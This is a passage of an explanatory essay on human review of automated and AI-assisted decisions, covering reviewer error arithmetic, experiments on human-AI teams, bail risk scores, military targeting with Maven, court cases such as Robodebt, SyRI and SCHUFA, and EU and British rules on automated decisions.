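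Human review can increase the number of wrong decisions even when the reviewer is much more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks every case and reverses 40 per cent of the wrong decisions and 4 per cent of the right ones. The reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 errors but also reverses 38 of the 950 correct decisions, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 68.

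Whether this reviewer helps depends on how good the system is.

| System's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 32 | 152 |
| 91 | 36 | 36 | 91 |
| 50 | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 46 |

A reviewer who improves a poor system can make a more accurate one worse. A system that errs in 5 per cent of cases makes 19 correct decisions for every error, so a reviewer must be at least 19 times as likely to reverse an error as a correct decision to avoid increasing the number of errors.

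The total number of errors can be misleading if some errors matter more than others. If the reviewer prevents 20 people from wrongly losing their income but wrongly pays 38 others a small sum, an office could reasonably prefer to keep the reviewer, even though the total rises to 68 errors.

An office could also review only the cases in which someone complains. Suppose 100 people complain, including 30 of the 50 whose cases the system got wrong. The same reviewer would fix 12 errors and add about 3, so 41 errors would remain. But people who don't know they can complain, or don't have the time, would get no review.

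### What experiments find

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together performed. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

On average, the combinations of people and AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was the better of the two, while adding the AI raised it by 0.46 when the person was better.

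Two tasks from one of the studies show the difference. People were right 55 per cent of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People were right 81 per cent of the time when identifying birds in photographs, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

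If so, human review works best where the system replaces the least human skill, and its effect on accuracy will get worse as systems improve. The experiments are also older than today's models, which are better than people at more tasks. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference. Dividing a task in advance, so that the AI handles only the parts it does better, might work better than review, but only three of the experiments tried this, and their results were inconclusive.

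### Laws that rely on a reviewer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some give officials discretion to overrule the machine, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green concludes that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require.

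An agency can easily avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve each output without reading it. Giving reviewers real discretion doesn't solve the problem, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully oneself. People miss problems that the system didn't flag, and follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training and instructions to verify the output have not eliminated automation bias, and explanations of the output can make people trust wrong advice more.

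Some guidelines treat a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often, which is a poor test. A perfect reviewer of the system with 50 errors would reverse 5 per cent of its decisions, while the reviewer who leaves 68 errors reverses 5.8 per cent. The office couldn't tell them apart by counting reversals, and requiring reviewers to disagree more often would probably add errors.

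Green's more serious complaint is that review makes a bad system look acceptable. Agency leaders choose the software, but the employee who approved its output takes the blame when it fails. Green would instead require an agency to justify the system in writing before using it, with evidence that any planned review works, and to get public approval. This would also meet much of the demand for democratic authorization, because the public would judge the whole arrangement rather than trust that a reviewer will catch mistakes.

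The evidence does not show that agencies should remove their reviewers and keep the software. Removing reviewers from a poor system may make things worse, so Green says an agency should improve or abandon a system it can't trust.

### Judges who see a risk score

A field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how risk scores affect a judge's bail decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first real-world experiment of its kind. At randomly chosen hearings, the judge saw a recommendation and the defendant's scores from the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. At the other hearings, the judge saw neither.

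Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. They counted cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved well after release without it, and release without cash bail as a mistake if the defendant did not behave well. As in the New York bail study, some of these outcomes are unknown. But because the score was included in a random set of hearings, the defendants in hearings with and without it were alike, so the researchers could estimate how much the score changed the judge's error rate without knowing the rate itself.

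The judge agreed with the recommendation 70 per cent of the time without seeing it and 75 per cent after seeing it. The judge's error rate did not detectably change. Automatically following the recommendations would have predicted missed court dates and violent crime less accurately than the judge did, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. The system recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25 per cent. The human decision protected defendants from a harsh system, though the score added little to the judge's decisions.

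*Triage Score* (2026) draws on a newer randomized trial of the same tool in Utah, in which the researchers also recorded all the information the judges had, including police affidavits. That should help them distinguish judges who ignore a score from judges who know something it leaves out.

In Virginia, judges overruled risk scores for reasons that had little to do with prediction. The state's courts began scoring nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk ones out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders with scores just above and below the cut-off. Those who barely qualified for a recommendation of diversion from prison or jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Judges therefore took the scores into account, but they diverted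 fewer than half of the people the tool recommended. The overall incarceration rate stayed the same, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

The judges' treatment of young people explains much of this. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young offenders had high scores, but courts have long been lenient with them because they seem less to blame. The scores raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, but the rise would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

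This leniency may show what human review is for, since the judges applied a principle about blame that the score left out. A study that counted only wrong predictions would count it as bad review. The same discretion also let the judges be more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants with the same high score. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence.

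### Who bothers to look

Checking a case takes effort, which seems wasted if the system is usually right. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models how this affects who should have the final say.

In their model, an organisation must choose between several options without knowing what they are worth. Its AI finds the best option for the organisation with probability *E*. A human employee chooses how hard to look and, with probability *e*, finds out what the options are worth. If the employee has the final say, they pick the option they prefer if they find it, and otherwise take the AI's suggestion. If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing.

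Suppose the employee's favourite option is worth 1 to the employee, the organisation's favourite is worth β, and looking costs the employee *e*²/2. An employee with the final say gains 1 by finding their favourite, but gives up the AI's suggestion, which was worth β*E* on average. An employee without the final say gains 1 only in the share of cases, 1 − *E*, where the AI finds nothing. The employee's best levels of effort are therefore

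*e* = 1 − β*E* if the employee has the final say

*e* = 1 − *E* if the AI has it

Suppose β is 0.5, and the organisation values its own favourite at 100 and the employee's at 90. The model then gives the following results.

| How often the AI finds the best option | Effort if the employee decides | Effort if the AI decides | Value if the employee decides | Value if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
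| 30% | 85% | 70% | 81 | 74 |
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 81 | 74 |
| 90% | 55% | 10% | 90 | 91 |

The employee looks less carefully as the AI improves, but their care drops less when they have the final say. Without any AI, the employee in this example would always look, and the organisation would get 90. With a mediocre AI it gets less than that, whoever decides, because the AI doesn't make up for the employee's reduced care. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation might prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or one whose suggestions its staff dislike, to keep staff from "falling asleep at the wheel".

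Having the final say motivates the employee in this model only because the employee and the organisation want different things. If their interests matched (β = 1), the employee would be equally happy with the AI's choice and would make the same effort either way. The model is also purely theoretical, and real reviewers may take care out of pride or fear of a lawsuit. Still, it identifies a problem that laws on human review tend to ignore, which is that an official who has to justify every departure from a score has less reason to study the file than one who has to justify the decision itself.

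The Department for Work and Pensions avoids part of the problem when it handles benefit advances, because its staff never see the fraud score and so can't defer to it.

### A final say at high speed

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raised the question of how much a human's final say matters when there is little time to use it. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and identifies possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the later total at 13,500 American strikes and says that Maven supported almost all of them.

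One of the strikes on the first day hit a girls' primary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other reports differ slightly. Most of what is known about what went wrong comes from anonymous officials. Egypt Independent (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, although lawmakers say an investigator submitted a first version in April and that Central Command, which runs the war, has held it since.

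Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the unpublished review, blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI (Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

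Petraeus may well be right, but we would still know little about how much anyone checked. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Seven people working around the clock could give each target a ten-minute review, but four-hour reviews would take 167 people. Officers may also have approved many of the targets before the war, so we can't infer from the pace of the strikes how long anyone spent on each. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, says the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small".

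Lack of time may not have been the only problem. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A person who approves a target without checking whether the building is still what the file describes has the authority to stop the strike but won't know whether there is a reason to.

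Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software can compare a file with recent images much faster than an analyst. But another automatic warning will achieve little if officers are free to ignore it too.

Larry Lewis, who used to advise the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported in July that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. A human decision also makes someone answerable only if others can find out who made it and why. The Associated Press (2026) reported that, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly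 accepted blame. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after civilians suffer grave harm. Such a rule would do more to make people answerable than requiring another person to approve each target.

### Why keep a reviewer who adds errors?

Someone could accept that a reviewer raises the number of errors from 50 to 68 and still want the reviewer. A claimant can ask an official for reasons, and the public can dismiss an official who abuses the office. On this view, having a person who answers for each decision is worth the 18 extra errors.

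But an agency can be answerable for its decisions without having a person redo every case. It could name an official who answers for the model, the threshold and the results, and let staff hear appeals. Involving both a person and a score in a decision can even make it less clear who is responsible. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. A low score may protect a judge from blame when someone they release reoffends. This might explain why sentences for sex offenders fell after the state introduced a risk score that it had designed to allow longer ones. If so, the score made the judges' incentives less lopsided by letting them attribute part of the decision to a formula, which made them less clearly responsible for it.

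The argument from respect is stronger when facts are in dispute or a decision depends on someone's circumstances. A person who explains why they missed an appointment wants somebody to understand the explanation and be able to act on it. A reviewer with two minutes and no power to change the result only appears to offer this.

In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined several possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and found that none supports it in general. Huq would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Green agrees that a general right may be unwise, but thinks that decisions involving ethics and context still need human judgment.

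Huq's proposal would probably protect people from bad predictions better than a hurried reviewer does. It helps someone less if they accept the prediction but object to its use. Even with a perfectly calibrated score, a young offender in Virginia might have wanted a judge to consider how much blame a 19-year-old deserves. A legislature could write leniency for the young into the formula, but it would have to foresee every such consideration.

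Another defence of review is that it keeps people practised at judging decisions. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly once people have set its goals. People would still have to choose those goals, ask for reasons, challenge decisions and withdraw from arrangements that had become harmful. They learn to do these things by practising, and each successful delegation removes a chance to practise. Yao calls the result "capacity dissolution": the system still produces decisions that look fine, but nobody can explain, contest or repair them any more. An agency might discover this only when its system fails and none of its staff remember how to decide a case.

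Yao argues conceptually and doesn't measure how fast such abilities fade. Yao also rejects human involvement for its own sake, so the argument doesn't require people to review everything. An office could have its staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output. If they erred in 15 per cent of cases and the system in 5 per cent, giving them 50 of every 1,000 cases would add about 5 errors, compared with the 18 that the reviewer adds. The office would also learn how its staff and its system compare. But about five more people would get a wrong decision so that officials could stay in practice, which is a reason to make appeals easy.

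## What have courts and inquiries found wrong with automated decisions?

People sometimes sue when appeals fail or don't exist. A few lawsuits and public inquiries have examined automated decisions in detail. Judges have mostly found that an agency had no legal authority for what it did, or that it left people unable to check and contest the result. They have seldom asked whether an agency may hand such decisions to software.

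### Robodebt and the averaged income

In 2015, the Australian government began using software to recover benefits that it thought it had overpaid since 2010–11. The software compared the income people had reported with their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply proof, it divided the year's taxable income evenly between fortnights and calculated a debt. The scheme, known as Robodebt, automated a rule that officials had written, which required only simple arithmetic and no machine learning.

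The rule was wrong because entitlement depended on what someone earned in each fortnight. Averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, according to The Conversation. Suppose a benefit of $500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300. A student claims it for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then takes a job and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Her tax record shows $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only $150 a fortnight, so the software calculates that she was overpaid $350 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her $4,550, although she owes nothing.

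According to Mortgage Business, the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people and agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

In November 2019, after the government had conceded, the Federal Court ruled in the case of Deanna Amato, who had received a study allowance. It declared that officials had no material before them that could show she owed the debt. The law let the government recover real overpayments, and an average of her income was not evidence of one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later found that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

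The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. A government that claims a debt normally has to prove it, but people who received these notices had to find payslips, sometimes years old, to show that they owed nothing. Those who couldn't find them were left with the debt.

Appeals did not stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the lower tier of an appeals tribunal had already rejected averaging in many decisions. The department did not challenge these decisions in the higher tier, where a published ruling might have affected everyone. So people who appealed could get their own debts cancelled, but the software kept sending the same demands to others.

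### SyRI and the secret risk model

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to find people worth investigating for benefit, tax or employment fraud. SyRI linked records from tax offices, benefits agencies, local councils and other bodies, covering up to 17 categories of data. It gave points for each sign of possible fraud, with more points for less likely signs, and flagged people whose total exceeded a threshold. Analysts then removed false positives and sent the remaining names to the agencies as risk reports. The minister could keep these reports for two years, and nobody had to tell the people concerned.

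The government described SyRI as a simple decision tree, which would make it another automated set of handwritten rules. The judges could not confirm this because the government refused to disclose the risk model. They accepted that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law would have allowed it. Agencies had used SyRI or its precursors in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014, and in five more after a law gave it a formal legal basis. They applied it only in what officials called problem districts.

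The Hague District Court held in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law behind SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud, violated the right to respect for private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud could justify some intrusion, and did not require the government to prove in advance that SyRI worked. But nobody outside the government could check the risk model, so nobody could tell whether it was picking people out because they were poor or had an immigrant background. The judges also found it hard to think of any personal data that SyRI could not use, and no independent body reviewed whether each project needed so much.

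The government chose to keep the SyRI model secret, arguing that people would change their behaviour if they knew the indicators. If SyRI really was a simple decision tree, the government could have explained it easily. Solicitors Journal's *Algorithmic power and the fragility of accountability* nevertheless presents the case as one in which proprietary code hides the reasons for decisions.

Unlike Robodebt, SyRI had a law authorizing it. According to OpenGlobalRights, that law passed without meaningful debate after nearly a decade of pilot projects with no specific legal basis, and several legislators later had trouble remembering their part in it. The case shows that a vote may establish little if legislators don't know what they are authorizing, and that courts applying human rights law can require more than a vote.

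The ruling did not forbid profiling. The judges left in place the agencies' general power to share data and refused to order the government to publish its models. They also distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which a Dutch appeals tribunal had let agencies match records to choose whom to inspect. Those agencies had used a limited set of data and risk profiles based on objective criteria.

However, the judges treated being flagged as serious in itself, even if no investigation followed. By that standard, the British benefits office could not dismiss complaints about its fraud model simply by pointing out that staff make the final decision on each flagged request.

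### Care hours in Arkansas and teacher ratings in Houston

In 2016, Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people received. Assessors instead entered answers to a long list of questions, and an algorithm sorted each person into a group with a fixed number of hours. The system recorded an amputee as having no foot problems. Researchers had designed the groups using data on how much care similar people received, but the software applied a fixed rule and did not learn from new cases.

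The change affected several thousand people. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. A federal judge found that the state's notices did not explain such cuts well enough for people to contest them. In a separate case, state courts blocked the algorithm because the agency had adopted it without giving the public the required notice. Both rulings left the state free to allocate care by formula if it announced the formula and explained the results.

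The Houston school district used software from the company SAS to rate its teachers. The software estimated pupils' test results from their past results, then rated teachers by how far the actual results were above or below the estimates. This is close to predictive optimization, with growth in test scores as the target. The district used low ratings as a reason to end teachers' contracts, but neither the district nor the teachers could reproduce the ratings, because SAS kept its method secret. A union with about 6,000 members sued.

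In 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim that the procedure was unfair to go to trial. A rating could be wrong because of a typing mistake or a fault in the code, and teachers had no way to find out. Since the software compared teachers with one another, correcting one rating could change others, and the district would not rerun the analysis for a single complaint. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over ratings they could not verify.

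The judge rejected another of the teachers' arguments, that the ratings were too unreliable to be a rational basis for dismissing anyone, because the Constitution lets governments use fairly crude measures. The district could therefore use a poor measure of teaching, but it probably had to give teachers a way to check it.

### State v. Loomis: a risk score that survived

Wisconsin's Supreme Court took a more lenient view of secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis denied taking part in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to two related charges, fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Courts across the state were using COMPAS, the commercial risk-assessment tool, an example of predictive optimization. It rated Loomis a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison.

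Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its formula secret. He also objected to being scored partly on his sex and on what similar people had done. The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information used to calculate the score, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

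The court did bar judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating a score as the deciding factor in a sentence. Reports that include the score must warn judges, among other things, that the formula is secret and that some studies suggest it overrates the risk posed by minority offenders. The first limit seems hard to enforce, since a judge who has seen a high score can always give other reasons for a long sentence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

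Loomis could check his data but not how his score was calculated, and in Houston that kind of access was not enough. The cases differ mainly in the role of the score. A Houston teacher could lose their job because of a score, while Loomis's score was officially only one consideration in his sentence. The Wisconsin court therefore relied on the judge to limit the score's influence, but experiments give only mixed support for such confidence in human review.

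### Article 22 and the credit scores

European law takes a more direct approach. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision if it is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- a law authorizes it and protects the person's interests;
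- the person has explicitly consented.

Organisations that rely on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Two of the exceptions resemble the theories of authorization by consent and by legislation, and have the same weaknesses. For example, a law authorizing a system may have received no more scrutiny than the law behind SyRI.

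The word "solely" could make the rule easy to avoid. A credit agency can say it only calculates a score and the bank decides, while the bank can say a member of staff was involved. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It told her the score and how scoring works in general, but withheld the weights it gave to different facts, saying they were a trade secret.

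In the SCHUFA case, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody would owe the woman an explanation, because the bank didn't know how the agency had calculated her score and the agency claimed not to have decided anything. The ruling places responsibility on the agency, which held much of the power, and this fits Stone and Mittelstadt's view that those who design a system are decision-makers too. It leaves open how much influence a score must have to count. The German judges had found that a low score from the agency led to refusal in almost all cases, but many scores have less influence than that.

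An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

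In the earlier loan example, the bank might therefore satisfy the ruling by telling the woman that it would have lent to her if she had owed £10,000. It would not have to explain why it refuses anyone whose risk is above 10 per cent, although she might most want to dispute that part of the policy.

### What has changed in Britain and the EU

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system of safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. According to Chambers, the restriction now covers only significant decisions that rely at least partly on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For other decisions, organisations must still tell people about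 the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. So British data protection law would no longer generally forbid the benefits office from letting its model refuse an advance by itself, provided the model used no special category data and the office kept these safeguards.

The EU has considered a similar change but has not made one. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions. Several member states also resisted. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) presented a compromise that kept the ban and its limited exceptions.

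The compromise would still make the contract exception easier to use. At present, a customer can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a loan contract because an employee could decide instead. Under the draft in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), that possibility would not by itself prevent a company from automating the decision. The customer would lose one of their main arguments, although the ban would formally remain in place.

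The package could also make it harder for people to find out what happened to them. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests for personal data that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. People often discover through such requests that they have a case. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers, for example, have used them to defend their rights at work. The member states' draft would instead require the organisation to show that the person intended to abuse the right to request data.

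None of this is law yet, so Article 22 and the two court rulings still apply in the EU. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can't start until the European Parliament has settled its own, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

A separate part of the package, which amends the EU's AI Act, has passed. The Act treats many systems for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, check data quality, keep records and design for human oversight. Organisations that use these systems to make decisions about people will have to tell those people, who will often have a right to an explanation of the system's role. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives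 the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI in products already subject to safety rules, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

The AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, even if it had applied in Australia. Its definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. A European government that averaged incomes in the same way would instead be accountable under data protection and administrative law.

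### Legal grounds and philosophical tests

The objections that succeeded in these cases fall into five groups, each of which has some counterpart in the philosophical debate.

| Legal ground | Where it arose | Closest philosophical concern |
|---|---|---|
| No legal authority | Robodebt; Arkansas, for adopting a rule without proper notice | Democratic authorization |
| No chance to contest | Houston | People's ability to defend their own interests |
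| No adequate reasons | Arkansas; Dun & Bradstreet | The right to an explanation |
| Burden of proof on the decision subject | Robodebt | Deciding for reasons that connect the facts to the law |
| Excessive or unchecked use of data | SyRI | Limits on concentrated power |

Courts ask for less than many of the philosophers do. Danaher wants people to be able to take part in public decisions and understand them, whereas the Arkansas courts asked only for a public announcement and a better letter. An agency could correct nearly all the defects in the table without giving up automation. It could also pass all these legal tests with a model that sorts people by predicted dishonesty, and someone who thinks the state has no right to do that would still object.

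No agency in these cases won the right to use a system by showing that it decided better than people. Inaccuracy did not always count against a system either, as the Houston teachers found. It mattered in Robodebt because the debts had no basis in law. Estlund's argument would lead us to expect roughly this, since he holds that being right doesn't give anyone authority over others.

An Australian court came closer to asking whether a machine can make an official decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an official entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that seemed to release a taxpayer from interest on his debt. The tax office later demanded the interest. The majority held that the letter was not a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of making one. Requiring a human decision therefore let the tax office disregard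 a letter its own software had produced, and harmed the taxpayer, whom the requirement might have been expected to protect.

A good reason for judges not to rule that agencies can never use risk scores is that this would take a political choice away from elected legislators. Legislators can ban a use altogether, as the AI Act does for some systems, including certain kinds of social scoring and predictions, based solely on profiling, that someone will commit a crime. Someone who thinks machines should never make a certain kind of decision therefore has a better chance of getting that use banned by a parliament than by a court.

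### Systems that nobody challenged

These cases don't show how often automated decisions go wrong. Suppose agencies run 1,000 systems, and people challenge five of them in court and win four times. Courts have then found 80 per cent of the challenged systems unlawful, but the share of all 1,000 that are unlawful could be anywhere from 0.4 per cent, if all the unchallenged systems are lawful, to 99.9 per cent, if none are.

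It is hard to tell whether court cases make automated decisions look worse or better than they usually are. Lawyers choose strong claims with sympathetic clients, so the systems that reach court may be unusually bad. But people can sue only if they know that a system affected them. Those who received a Robodebt notice knew that the government was demanding money, whereas people with a SyRI risk report might never have found out. Small harms also seldom justify the cost of a lawsuit, so an extra day's wait for a benefit advance is unlikely to reach a judge, however many people experience it.

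The cases don't show that the methods these systems replaced were better. A judge can find that a notice gave no reasons without deciding whether nurses used to allocate care more sensibly.

A court ruling that upholds a system is weak evidence that the system is fair, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows. The tax authority made tens of thousands of parents repay childcare allowances, often in full because of small mistakes. It chose whom to check partly by using a risk model that considered whether applicants were Dutch citizens. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. In 2020, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and that the administrative courts were among those responsible.

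## Do people accept decisions made by machines, and does acceptance matter?

Most people who receive an automated decision never take it to court. Some think the decision was legitimate, while others don't know that they could object. Experiments suggest that people are wary of machines that decide alone, but accept many automated decisions if a person oversees them. Acceptance helps institutions work, but it is weak evidence that anyone has a right to decide.

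### Importance, errors and oversight

In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) asked 599 Americans recruited online how legitimate various government decisions were. Each person rated 30 short descriptions on a scale from −100 to +100. About half read about decisions by a computer program, and the rest read about similar decisions by people. The researchers randomly varied the subject of the decision, the source of the data and the error rate. For the computer program, they also varied whether the organisation told citizens about it, hired a professional to oversee it, or did neither.

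| What the computer decides | Average rating | Gain from having an overseer rather than only telling citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Which potholes to repair | +2 | 2 (not significant) |
| Which neighbourhoods police patrol | −5 | 17 |
| How to fund schools | −8 | 9 |
| Which health services a patient gets | −11 | 13 |
| Who gets parole | −13 | 19 |

Ratings were lower for more important decisions, whether a computer or people decided. Parole was rated about 14 points lower than repairing potholes when a computer decided and 10 points lower when people did. Much of the drop therefore has little to do with whether a machine decides. Every description said that at least 10 per cent of the decisions were wrong, and people may reasonably expect more of any process that can keep someone in prison.

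Oversight made a large difference. Computer decisions averaged −26 with neither notice nor oversight, −4 with notice, and +9 with an overseer. The descriptions gave the error rate separately, so a system that wrongly denied care to 30 per cent of patients made as many errors with an overseer as without one. Respondents therefore gave credit for oversight that did not reduce errors. They may have valued having someone to hold responsible, but the result also supports Green's warning that human review can make a bad system look acceptable.

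Decisions by people averaged −9, worse than decisions by a supervised computer. The comparison is unfair because nobody supervised the people, so it doesn't show that the public would prefer the computer if both were supervised.

### Politicians, algorithms or both

In 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich published an experiment on who should divide the EU's budget. They gave 572 members of a German volunteer panel a text in which politicians decided, an algorithm decided, or politicians chose among an algorithm's suggestions. Participants then rated the process on several five-point scales.

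Politicians scored only 1.9 on whether ordinary people could influence the decision. The algorithm scored about half a point lower, and the mixed arrangement about a quarter. The algorithm also did worse than politicians on fairness and on whether participants accepted the result, while the mixed arrangement did about as well as politicians. Participants rated the algorithm 3.15 on achieving the EU's goals, compared with 3.37 for politicians, although Starke and Lünich had expected the algorithm to score higher.

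Participants had good reason to be sceptical. The text promised "optimal results" from all available data without explaining how anyone would tell the system what an optimal budget was. They were also right that removing elected politicians would leave voters with less influence.

A later experiment, Lünich, Roth and Starke's *With AI through the energy crisis* (2026), tested a more realistic use by asking 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. Respondents thought they had slightly more say when politicians decided without AI, but their ratings of the process and the outcome didn't detectably differ. Describing the energy supply as a matter of national security didn't detectably change these results. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara found more support in Britain and Japan for AI that helps legislators than for AI that replaces them.

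### Benefits and the loss of control

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) studied what people dislike about automated government by giving 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work as they do now. Others had AI doing routine tasks and explained the benefits. Some of these AI descriptions also included a paragraph about a drawback: that the government would come to depend on the AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

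Reading about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.2 to 3.7, but it also increased people's sense that they were losing control, from 4.1 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Reading about any of the three drawbacks raised that sense of losing control to about 5.4 and reduced trust below the level for human officials. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

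These reactions seem sensible, but they may not be reactions to AI. None of the descriptions had human officials making decisions that nobody could challenge, and people might have disliked that just as much. If so, an office could address much of the objection by offering a proper appeal. General assurances seem to help less. In a Belgian experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), information about ethical AI had little effect on people's trust.

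### Applying for a job that ChatGPT will judge

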